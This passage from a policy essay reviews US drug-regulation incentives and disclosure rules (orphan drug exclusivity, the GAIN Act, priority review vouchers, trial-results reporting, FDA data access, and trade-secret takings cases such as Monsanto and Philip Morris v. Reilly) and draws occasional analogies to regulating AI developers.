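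Before the Act, the FDA had approved only 38 drugs for rare diseases, according to Saltonstall, Ross and Kim (2024), in *The Orphan Drug Act at 40*. By the end of 2022 it had granted 882 initial approvals covering 392 diseases, with six times as many in the latest decade as in the first (*A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*). *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* counts 693 different drugs, fewer than the number of approvals because one drug can have several rare-disease uses. It also finds that orphan drugs made up 46% of new American approvals from 2011 to 2022. Even so, about 95% of the more than 7,000 known rare diseases have no approved treatment.

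It is harder to say how much of this growth the Act caused. Peter Saltonstall, then president of the patient organisation NORD, said that more than nine in ten orphan products would not exist without it (BioSpace's *Orphan Drug Act Boosted Rare Disease Therapies, But Access is Uneven*). The statistical evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared long-recognised rare diseases with diseases slightly too common to qualify, and found that the Act raised the annual number of new trials for the rare ones by 68%. That would mean about four in ten of the trials that followed would not have happened without it. For the rarest diseases the increase lasted only a few years, probably because companies were bringing out drugs they had shelved as unprofitable.

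Yin's result also provides little evidence about exclusivity. Most orphan drugs have patents, which protect them more broadly, so Yin treated the tax credit as the main incentive and left the seven years of exclusivity out of the model. BioSpace reports that only 14% of the 552 orphan drugs still on sale faced competition, but that the seven-year period kept competitors away from just 61 of them. Some of the other drugs without competitors probably sell too little to attract a generic maker.

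Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, compared patients whose diseases were just rare enough to qualify under the Act with patients whose diseases were just too common. If the Act had made many more drugs available, the first group should have received more prescriptions. Matheny found no significant difference, possibly because the incentives had also raised prices.

### Fitting the drug to the definition

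A company with a drug for a common disease can qualify for the Orphan Drug Act's incentives by dividing the disease into smaller ones. Yin calls this balkanization and estimates that it accounts for about a quarter of the trials the Act generated. At least a tenth of the Act's apparent effect came from relabelling trials that companies would have run anyway.

Some subdivisions are medically sound, so Yin had to distinguish them from artificial ones. If companies were simply targeting drugs better, they should have subdivided rare diseases as readily as common ones. But they seldom did this, and mostly subdivided diseases that affected slightly more than 200,000 people, for which a small reduction in the patient count was enough to earn the credit. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than expected from the official patient numbers, which means companies sought approval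 for a narrow group and then sold to the wider market.

The distinction has become harder to draw as drugs have become more specific. About 5% of non-small-cell lung cancers have a rearranged ALK gene, and *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* notes that three drugs aimed at that group all received orphan status. Lung cancer is common, but these drugs do target one form of it. The FDA would have to judge whether a company would have developed such a drug without the incentive, and the company would gain by saying no.

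Companies can also add rare uses to a drug that already sells well. Of 432 drugs with orphan approvals between 1983 and 2017, 108 had more than one (*Market Exclusivity for Drugs with Multiple Orphan Approvals (1983–2017)*). Each new use starts another seven years of exclusivity. The Center for Biosimilars reports that drugs with five approvals gained 13.4 years this way, and that thirteen drugs gained at least ten. One of the thirteen was adalimumab, a best-selling arthritis drug. These figures probably overstate the protection because the later years may cover only the newer uses, a question companies and the FDA have disputed in court.

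Until 2026 the Act's wording protected a drug for the "same disease or condition". The FDA read this narrowly, and under a rule it issued in 2013, exclusivity covered only the approved use (Mayer Brown (2025)). If the FDA approved a drug only for adults with a rare disease, a second company could win approval to sell the same drug for children with that disease. In *Catalyst v. Becerra*, however, a federal appeals court held that exclusivity covered the whole disease. The FDA then applied the ruling only to the product in that case and kept its own rule for all others, which led to more lawsuits, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Getting its Fix*.

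Congress ended the dispute in the FDA's favour on 3 February 2026. Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains that the statute now protects the "same approved use or indication" within a rare disease. A company therefore gets exclusivity only for uses it has tested well enough to win approval. But the narrower rule does not stop relabelling, and a company may still have reason to seek approval for one small group of patients at a time.

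An AI scheme that paid developers for each evaluation would invite similar behaviour, since a developer could divide one assessment into several.

### Five more years for antibiotics

Bacteria become resistant to existing antibiotics, so doctors need new ones. But they need to hold the new ones in reserve, because heavy use increases resistance, and patients take antibiotics for only days or weeks. Most antibiotics therefore reach peak annual sales of only $100 million to $500 million, compared with more than $1 billion for a new cancer drug (*The Next Frontier*).

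Congress responded in 2012 with the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act. It adds five years of exclusivity for antibacterial and antifungal drugs that treat serious or life-threatening infections, so a new active ingredient gets ten years instead of five. Developers of qualifying drugs also get more frequent contact with FDA staff during trials and a faster review.

The extra exclusivity runs at the same time as any patent, so it adds no time for a drug that reaches the market with ten years of patent life left, as *The future of antibiotics* points out. It may still add some protection, because a generic maker can get a patent struck down in court but cannot challenge FDA exclusivity in the same way.

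Even when the extra years do lengthen a drug's protection, they come late. Suppose they will bring the company $20 million a year in additional profit, or $100 million in total, and that the company values money 10% less for each year it has to wait. Majewska (2022), in *Incentivizing novelty in antibiotic development*, uses a formula that gives the value today as

value = $20 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) × 0.9^T

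where T is the number of years until the extra period begins.

| Years until the extra period begins | Value today of the $100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | $82 million |
| 5 | $48 million |
| 10 | $29 million |
| 15 | $17 million |

A company five years from launch would use the third row, because the drug's ordinary five years of exclusivity come before the reward. A company about to begin human trials, which take ten to twelve years, would use the last row or an even lower value. It would also multiply the $17 million by at most 0.15, because fewer than 15% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. The promise of $100 million is therefore worth at most about $2.5 million when the company decides whether to start trials.

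The value of extra years of exclusivity also depends on when a drug earns its revenue. *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Kong and Zhao, 2025) found that drugs earn on average 71% of their discounted lifetime revenue in their first nine years on the market. It predicts that five more years of exclusivity would raise lifetime revenue by nearly 20% for cancer drugs and about 12% for drugs against infections, but by less than 4% for hormonal drugs and drugs that act on the immune system. A higher price from the first day of sale would avoid this unevenness. Since 2019, England has tried another remedy, a subscription that pays for access to an antibiotic rather than for each dose. Years added at the end would be worth even less to AI developers, because their models become outdated quickly.

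### Whether the antibiotic reward worked

Kong and Zhao nevertheless found that the GAIN Act had an effect. Using data from 2005 to 2019, they compared antibiotics and antifungals with antivirals and vaccines, which did not qualify. Patent filings rose by 47% relative to the comparison group. The number of drugs starting phase 3, the last and largest stage of trials, rose by about 85%, although that estimate is only weakly significant. The response was strongest for drugs with patents 10 to 20 years old, as one would expect if companies valued protection that outlasts the patent.

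But Kong and Zhao found no increase in phase 1, the first stage of human trials. The Act seems mainly to have revived projects that had stalled. For instance, the start-up Zavante began developing an intravenous form of fosfomycin, which doctors in some other countries had used since the 1970s. The drug had three years of patent protection left, and the company's chief executive said the project would have been impossible without the Act. Laboratory research increased by about a third, but only in 2019, so it is unclear whether more new drugs will follow.

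Majewska's results are less encouraging. Eligible drugs in human trials became about 21 percentage points more likely to advance to the next stage, but drugs that used a new technology did not benefit. This is a serious failing because bacteria may already have defences against drugs that resemble existing ones. However, more of the novel projects moved from the laboratory into human trials. In a long-term simulation, research grants and the extra exclusivity together produced 20% more new antibiotics, mostly because of the grants.

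Majewska also estimated what the five years were worth to a company with a drug in trials. In that calculation, a $1 million grant raised the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, and eligibility for the extra exclusivity raised it by about 23 points. The ratio implies that eligibility was worth roughly $17.5 million. This estimate is very rough because the 23-point figure is not statistically significant, but $17.5 million is small compared with the cost of bringing a drug to market.

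Three of the early approvals, Dalvance, Orbactiv and Sivextro, also owed little to the Act, because they were already in late-stage development when it passed (Clinical Trials Arena's *Is the GAIN Act stimulating antibiotic R&D?*). In its five-year report to Congress, the FDA said it had granted 147 designations of eligibility, but that none of the 12 approved antibacterials worked in a new way (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Joins Chorus Of Concerns About Results Of GAIN Act*). Kong and Zhao consider it too strict to judge the drugs by whether they work in a new way, because new combinations and new uses can also help patients, but they acknowledge that antibiotic developers have continued to go bankrupt.

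### Priority review vouchers

A priority review voucher separates the reward from the sales of the drug that earns it. When the FDA approves an eligible drug, the company receives a voucher for a faster review of another drug, which the FDA aims to finish in six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it.

Congress created vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007, rare diseases in children in 2012, and medical countermeasures, such as treatments for public health emergencies, in 2016. Under the children's programme, the drug must itself qualify for priority review and contain an active ingredient the FDA has never approved (RARE Daily's *Trump Signs Legislation to Reauthorize PRV Program* (2026)).

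A voucher is worth most to a company with a potential best-seller, because it lets the company start selling the drug about four months earlier. Prices have varied widely. Knight Therapeutics sold a voucher to Gilead for $125 million in 2014, and United Therapeutics sold one to AbbVie for $350 million in 2015. By the time of a 2020 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers and companies had sold 17 (Endpoints News' *Are priority review voucher programs stimulating drug development?*).

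One advantage of vouchers is that a small company can sell one soon after its drug is approved, even if the drug itself will never earn much. But the sale does not necessarily pay for more research. Rethink Priorities' *Priority Review Vouchers* found that the proceeds went either to the shareholders of small companies or towards further work on neglected tropical diseases, some of which was only promised. Large companies tended to keep their vouchers for their own profitable drugs.

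Vouchers can also reward companies for drugs that already exist. Knight earned the voucher it sold to Gilead by getting American approval for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that doctors abroad had already used for years. The approval may have had some value, but the voucher had not caused anyone to invent the drug.

The evidence that vouchers change research is thin. GAO's *Drug Development* (2020) reports that some studies found little or no effect, while all seven developers GAO interviewed said vouchers were a factor in their decisions. The developers know their own reasoning, but they also benefit from the programme. A separate study of the voucher programme for rare pediatric diseases found no significant change in the number of treatments entering trials after the programme began (Pink Sheet's *Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Not Generating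 New Drug Trials*).

The FDA once wanted to end the voucher programme for rare paediatric diseases. In 2016 it told GAO that vouchers added to its workload and that it had no evidence they had encouraged new treatments (Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*). It suggested that exclusivity might work better. This preference is understandable, because exclusivity takes little of reviewers' time, whereas a voucher holder can make them speed up the review of a drug of no particular medical importance.

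GAO thought it was still too early to judge (Brennan (2016), in *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*). The programme later lapsed, but Congress revived it in the same February 2026 law that settled the orphan dispute. By then the FDA had changed its position and, according to the law firm WSGR, had asked for the renewal. The FDA can now grant children's vouchers until 30 September 2029 (McGuireWoods' *Will Congress ‘Give Kids a Chance’ by Resurrecting FDA’s Rare Pediatric PRV*). The programme has produced 63 vouchers for drugs against 47 diseases (Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*), though the count does not show how many of those drugs companies would have developed anyway.

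### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced another kind of voucher, created without new legislation. The FDA promises voucher holders a review in one to two months. BioCentury's *Makary’s priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* reported that only American companies could apply and that the criteria were not directly related to patient benefit. The FDA announced its first decision under the programme that December, and at least 18 products have received vouchers (Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*).

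Critics object to how the FDA awards these vouchers. Public Citizen's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the programme and that its shifting criteria include factors unrelated to a drug's safety or effectiveness. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, says the administration uses the vouchers to score political wins, and cites whistleblowers who described a "culture of fear" among senior FDA staff (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss' *Auchincloss Calls FDA Voucher Program ‘Illegal,’ Warns Of Political Pressure* (2026)). He has also complained that the FDA had not made disclosures for eight senior reviewers (BioSpace's *FDA’s Commissioner’s Priority Voucher Program ‘Shrouded in Secrecy,’ Democratic Rep Says*).

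Speed is the other concern. Public Citizen considers the review times dangerously short, and CSPI's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) also warns of danger to consumers. Richard Pazdur, who briefly served as the FDA's top drug official, argues that the agency should ask which parts of a review it can speed up, instead of first promising a review in two or three months. By January 2026 the FDA was assessing how much staff time the pilot used (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Gauging Impact, Resource Use In Commissioner’s Voucher Pilot*). Evaluators of AI models already work to tight deadlines, so promising faster reviews would put similar pressure on them unless the government also paid for more staff.

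Drug companies like faster reviews, but they too want clearer rules. Nine months after the launch, would-be applicants still could not tell how the FDA chose among products (BioSpace, *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*). In July 2026 industry groups asked the agency to be more transparent and to explain how it would make the pilot permanent (Al-Faruque 2026, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). Clearer rules matter because a company will not change its research for a reward if it cannot predict whether it will qualify.

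## Rules that require trial results without a reward

Governments can also require companies to disclose information without a reward. Congress did this for clinical trials in 2007, when it required companies and universities to publish summaries of their results and let the FDA fine those that did not. How well the law has worked matters for AI, because a government that can get disclosure by requiring it does not need to offer exclusivity in return.

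### The duty to report

The 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, applies to most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not to phase 1 trials or small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) must register it at the start on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Outsiders can then notice if its results never appear.

The sponsor has a year to post the results. The year starts when the last patient makes their last visit for the trial's main measurement, even if researchers keep following the patients afterwards, according to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* by Oxford University's Bennett Institute. Some sponsors can get up to two more years.

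Sponsors must report the results in standard tables of outcomes and side effects, and a journal article does not satisfy this duty. The tables are usually more complete than articles, especially on safety. Since 2017 sponsors have also had to post the protocol, or trial plan. But Morten and Kapczynski (2021), in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, point out that sponsors need not post individual patient records or the full study reports they send to the FDA. A company could therefore comply fully and still show the public much less than it shows the regulator.

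### Fines that the FDA does not impose

If results are missing, the FDA can send the sponsor a warning, called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that still posts nothing after 30 days risks a fine of up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. At that rate, a year of noncompliance would cost about $5.5 million. The government can also withhold grants.

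The FDA has hardly used these powers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026 and eight formal notices, the first in 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* that the FDA's own list showed no fines in the previous five years. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to start imposing fines. The agency refused, citing its discretion, but Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* notes that it agreed to make the pre-notices public.

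### How many trials report

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the Bennett Institute published the best-known study of compliance in The Lancet in 2020. They found that sponsors had reported only 40.9% of the trials they examined on time, and 63.8% by September 2019, including late results.

More than six years later, the reporting rate is only slightly higher. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, so about 70% had been reported. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not say which years it had examined, so the two studies may not be comparable. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Not all of them had broken the law, since some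 sponsors seem to have had valid extensions or results still in quality review, according to Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results*.

Late reporting is common in Europe too. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that sponsors there post 48% of results within the legal time limit and that the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, is introducing new enforcement measures.

Companies do better with trials that the FDA has asked them to run after approving a drug. RAPS's *Study* describes an analysis of 88 such trials, of which companies had finished 76 by the end of 2023. They had published the results of 67, either on the register or elsewhere. But they had published 94% of the completed efficacy trials and only 75% of the completed safety trials. An AI evaluator would worry about the same imbalance because it most needs to see safety results.

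### Why the gap has not closed

Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner when the reminders went out, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think this happens in a limited number of cases. In their experience, sponsors more often miss deadlines, lose the employee who was handling the report, or go out of business. Lawyers who work with sponsors may judge them charitably, but concealment is still unlikely to be the main cause, because companies report more reliably than universities do despite having more money at stake when a trial fails.

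In *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan similarly distinguishes companies that stay silent because bad results would hurt a valuable product from the many academic researchers who do so because the grant has run out and the staff have left. By Fagan's figures, reporting a trial costs roughly $4,600 to $5,400, for about 40 hours of a medical writer's time and some administrative fees. The researcher gets almost nothing in return, since posting results does not count as a publication and rarely helps to win the next grant.

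A sponsor that weighs costs and benefits will compare the cost of reporting with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose that 3,000 trials are overdue and that each year the FDA fines one sponsor, chosen at random, the maximum of $5.5 million. The expected penalty is then about $1,800 per trial, so it is cheaper not to report. With three such fines a year, it would be about $5,500, which is slightly more than reporting costs. On these assumptions, a few fines a year would be enough to persuade sponsors that simply find reporting a nuisance, but would not deter a company from withholding results that could destroy a billion-dollar drug.

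Fagan argues that fines also fail with researchers who have no money left to do the work. He would pay $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete set of results. For 1,000 to 2,000 trials a year, this would cost $3 million to $10 million, which insurers, drug companies and AI developers would help cover by buying bulk access to the data. He concedes that the payment might only make researchers indifferent to reporting, in which case they would need a small bonus as well. The proposal is sensible, but a funder could achieve much the same by holding back the last few thousand dollars of each grant until the results are public.

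Fagan thinks only strong penalties would change companies' behaviour for the most valuable drugs, and he suggests these could include losing exclusivity. This reverses the usual incentive, because the company would keep its protection only if it disclosed. Publicity can also help. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that compliance rose among 39 lagging sponsors after its campaigners contacted them. California's frontier AI law also combines a duty to publish with fines, so its effect may depend on whether the state ever seeks them.

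### What the regulator's file adds

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must send the agency the results of its trials, including the failures, but doctors have long depended on whatever researchers chose to publish.

In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the trials filed with the FDA with those published. They searched the medical journals for each of the 74 trials that companies had filed to win approval for 12 antidepressants.

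| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read the 51 published trials would have thought that nearly all of them had succeeded, but the FDA judged that only about half of all 74 trials had. The drugs' average benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real effect. These trials predate the 2007 law, but Fagan cites more recent research which found that the bias towards publishing positive results remains strong.

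Researchers can also mislead readers by changing what they measure. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Independent researchers checked a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers against its protocol and found that the drug had failed on every outcome the trial had planned to measure. The published article reported other outcomes instead and called the drug effective. Morten and Kapczynski recount that doctors were at one time writing more than two million Paxil prescriptions a year for children.

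The regulator's own reviewers can miss things too. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes, and later research found signs of the danger in data the FDA had almost three and a half years before the manufacturer withdrew the drug. In 2005, outside researchers who saw the data on a new diabetes drug, muraglitazar, found a heart risk that both the FDA and its advisory committee had overlooked, and helped keep the drug off the market. AI developers' internal safety teams could make similar mistakes, which is a reason to let more than one outside group see the evidence.

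The best-known use of released files concerns Tamiflu, an influenza drug. In the 2000s and early 2010s, governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling it and a similar drug, Relenza. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, had reported in 2006 on how well such drugs prevented complications, but by 2009 they doubted the published evidence. They spent years asking for the unpublished trial reports, helped by a public campaign by the British Medical Journal. In 2014, with data from 46 trials, they concluded that the drugs had not been shown to prevent the spread of influenza, reduce hospital admissions or limit complications. The World Health Organization downgraded Tamiflu on its list of essential medicines in 2017.

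Released files can also expose failings in regulation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University obtained internal FDA records on fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and showed that doctors were prescribing it to patients whose risk of overdose was too high. The FDA then tightened its rules.

### Getting the files out

Congress promised in 1984 to open the FDA's files, but this has not happened, and voluntary disclosure has not made up for it. In 2018 the FDA started a pilot that invited companies to let it publish parts of their study reports. Only Janssen agreed, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020.

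The EMA has gone much further. Since 2010 it has released trial documents to European residents who ask for them, and in 2020 the EU's highest court rejected a drug company's challenge to this practice. In 2015 the agency also adopted a policy of publishing study reports, protocols and statistical plans without waiting for a request. Companies prepare the redacted versions, and the agency checks them against a narrow definition of commercial confidentiality. Morten and Kapczynski report that the agency published data on more than 130 drugs. It suspended the policy in 2018 because of its workload and resumed publication only in 2023.

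When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why. It used to keep these letters confidential, and companies could describe them to investors as they liked. It recently began publishing them as it issues them, even for drugs that have never reached the market. According to RAPS's *Expert*, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, says that this breaks the agency's own regulations and federal administrative law and could hinder its discussions with companies. Her legal argument may be stronger for unapproved drugs, because companies have a better claim to confidentiality there. Publishing such letters lets a regulator inform the public without relying on companies to report, although the letters contain the agency's reasons and not the underlying data.

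Anyone who wants the underlying trial data usually has to file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In December 2016, the journalist Charles Seife requested the study reports, protocols and statistical plans of two trials of eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug sold as Exondys 51, along with correspondence about the trials. The FDA had approved the drug that year against the recommendation of its review panel, and it cost close to $1 million per patient per year.

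The FDA declined to expedite Seife's request, so he sued in May 2017 with free help from lawyers at Yale, including Morten and Kapczynski. He received more than 35,000 pages, many too heavily redacted to use. The drug's maker, Sarepta, joined the case on the FDA's side. In 2019, in a case about a different agency, the Supreme Court changed the test for confidentiality. Until then, the government generally could withhold a company's information only by showing that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Under the new test, it could be enough that the company kept the information private and had given it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

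Seife lost on appeal in 2022. The court considered a 2016 amendment that lets agencies withhold records only if they can foresee harm from releasing them. According to the think tank IFP, the court held that harm to the company's commercial or financial interests was enough. That standard is easy to meet, since results showing that a drug does not work would harm its maker's finances. The public's need for the information did not outweigh that harm.

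### Access for qualified researchers

Morten and Kapczynski want the FDA to release data on its own initiative, on the day it approves a drug or soon afterwards, when doctors and insurers are deciding whether to prescribe or cover it. Anyone could read the lightly redacted study reports and the FDA's internal reviews. Researchers would have to apply to the FDA and explain their purpose to see more sensitive material, such as individual patients' records. The agency would give priority to non-commercial research.

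Successful applicants would sign a contract not to pass on the data, use them commercially, submit them to a regulator to get a rival product approved, or try to identify patients. The contract could also require them to publish their findings promptly. For extra security, the FDA could keep the data on its own server, where researchers would run their analyses without taking a copy. AI developers already give some evaluators similar access to models.

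Patient records are worth this trouble because summaries can obscure a drug's risks. When researchers obtained individual records from 33 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, they found a higher risk of heart attack than the summary data had suggested.

Between 2014 and 2018, Johnson & Johnson shared data from more than 200 trials through a project at Yale that protects data with both contracts and a secure server. Researchers produced at least a dozen publications from the data, and nobody found evidence that a competitor had misused it. This is encouraging, but the company took part voluntarily, and companies with more to hide might not have.

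Privacy is the most serious objection. An insurer or a landlord might match a record to a person even if it has no name on it, and the risk grows as companies collect more personal data. Morten and Kapczynski accept that no contract can rule this out, and that the FDA should withhold some records altogether, such as reports of side effects in patients with rare diseases.

Companies also say that competitors would take advantage of their data and techniques, making new drugs less worthwhile to develop. Morten and Kapczynski answer that companies will keep running trials as long as approval requires them, and that no study has conclusively shown that secrecy gives companies a significant incentive to innovate. Approval explains why companies would still test the drugs they develop, but does not show that they would develop as many. The better answer is the contract, which keeps the most sensitive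 data away from competitors. The contract is hard to enforce against a researcher who later joins a rival and remembers a useful idea, but the rival would learn much less this way than from open publication.

Controlled access does not protect against bad publicity, which Morten and Kapczynski suspect is often the real worry. A federal appeals court has made the same observation.

Copying the scheme for AI would take more than similar contracts and servers. The FDA could share trial data because companies must already submit them to get approval to sell a drug. No American agency holds comparable data on each frontier model, so researchers would still need developers to give them access.

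## Trade secrets, takings and the pesticide model

A government could order AI developers to publish their model internals instead of rewarding them for doing so. In the United States, a developer would probably sue, and one of its main arguments would be that the government was taking its property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation.

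### When a rule becomes a taking

A government takes property when it seizes a field to build a road. A rule that only limits what owners can do with their property may also be a taking if it goes too far. To decide, courts usually weigh three factors: how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. But a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is automatically a taking.

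The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. A company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and in bankruptcy the secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee. Because publication destroys a trade secret, forcing a company to publish one may amount to taking it.

Micah Musser, a law student at New York University, explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that trade secret law is often the only legal protection AI developers have. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces model weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, such as a general description of a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data selection and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application.

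### What Monsanto had been promised

The chemical company Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. To register a pesticide for sale, it had to submit such data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or, before 1970, the Department of Agriculture. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data to assess another's application, and to release much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the new rules.

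The Supreme Court overturned that decision. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could later use or release be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Pesticide law did not say how the government could use or release safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A company could mark data as trade secrets, which the EPA could not publish or use for a rival without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
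| From 1 October 1978 | Congress had set out when the EPA could use or publish the data | No |

In the middle period, Monsanto could reasonably rely on the government's explicit guarantee. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway. The Court noted that Monsanto could have sold a pesticide only abroad if it valued secrecy more than the American market.

The ruling on the earliest data is the hardest to defend. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in dissent that a general criminal statute already forbade officials to release trade secrets, and that the government had in practice kept the data confidential. The majority thought a company in an industry of such public concern should have foreseen that the government might later favour disclosure. But the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, and the majority did protect Monsanto's expectations about data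 submitted in that later period. If American law doesn't specify what a regulator may do with an AI developer's secrets, neither the developer nor the regulator can be sure how a court would rule.

Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using or releasing even the data from the middle period. It could only seek payment, first through arbitration where available and then by suing the government. A similar ruling on a frontier model's weights could leave taxpayers with a very large bill.

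The Court also limited the losses for which a company can claim. Releasing its data may be a taking if they help a competitor register a product or improve its technology. But the company has no claim if customers stop buying because the data reveal harmful side effects, since it has lost sales rather than an advantage over competitors. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not claim compensation for customers it lost because of an evaluator's published findings.

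### Making rivals pay for the data

The 1978 rules are also a working alternative to drug data exclusivity, which makes a generic maker wait for a fixed period and then lets it rely on the originator's trials without paying. For a pesticide with a new active ingredient, the first company got ten years of exclusive use of its data, starting when the EPA registered the product. From then until 15 years after the first company had submitted the data, a rival could rely on them if it offered to pay. For other data, such as a new study of an old ingredient, the company that submitted them generally got only the right to payment.

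Suppose a company submitted its studies in 1980 and the EPA registered the pesticide in 1982. Rivals would need the company's permission to use the studies until 1992. From 1992 to 1995 they would have to pay to use them, and from 1995 they could use them for free.

The two companies had 90 days to agree on a price. If they failed, either could ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision was final unless someone had committed fraud or other misconduct. The EPA did not hold up the rival's registration in the meantime, so the first company could not delay a competitor by haggling. If the first company refused to take part, it lost its right to payment. Congress wanted to spare companies from repeating expensive research and to bring more competitors into the market.

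The same amendments let the public see the methods and results of safety tests, even if they were trade secrets. The EPA generally had to withhold manufacturing processes and details of the inert ingredients mixed with the active one, unless releasing them was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It also could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

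A rival that read the published studies still had to wait or pay before using them to register its own product. Eisenberg proposed essentially the same arrangement for drugs.

The weak point was the price, because Congress had not told arbitrators how to set it. If a set of studies cost $10 million, one arbitrator might order a rival to pay half of that. Another might award a share of the profits the rival made by entering the market sooner, which could be far more or less than $5 million. The trial judge called the arbitration rules arbitrary and vague. Several companies had offered to pay, but no arbitration over Monsanto's data had yet taken place, so the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the rules were constitutional.

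AI training data and methods would be harder to price than pesticide data. An arbitrator in a pesticide case can at least start with the cost of a defined set of studies. The value of a training method to a rival depends on the rival's other methods and on how soon it would have discovered the method itself. The pesticide scheme also works only because the rival needs the EPA's approval. An AI company that learned a competitor's method could use it without any American regulator's approval, so it would never reach a point at which it had to pay.

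### Tobacco companies' recipes

Massachusetts offered companies much less in return for their secrets. A 1996 law required tobacco companies to list the added ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish this information if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies argued that the lists would help competitors copy brands such as Marlboro, some of them worth billions of dollars. They had tried and failed to work out one another's recipes by chemical analysis.

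In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies by two votes to one. Judge Juan Torruella weighed the three usual factors and concluded that the state would destroy the companies' secrets for a speculative benefit to health. Judge Bruce Selya thought it was enough that the companies reasonably expected their recipes to stay secret, and he saw no good reason to limit automatic takings to land.

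Judge Kermit Lipez dissented because the state might publish only the harmful ingredients, which he thought it could do without compensating the companies. The companies would also get 60 days' notice and could halt publication by suing. But he agreed that publishing the full ingredient lists would almost certainly be a taking.

Two other states had avoided this problem. Texas required the same brand-by-brand lists but did not publish trade secrets, and Minnesota made companies report publicly whether they used certain substances. The companies complied with both laws and never challenged them. Torruella doubted that Massachusetts needed to go further.

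Musser writes that this is the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Courts normally make owners seek payment instead of blocking the law, but Massachusetts did not argue on appeal that the companies should be limited to that remedy.

### xAI's suit against California

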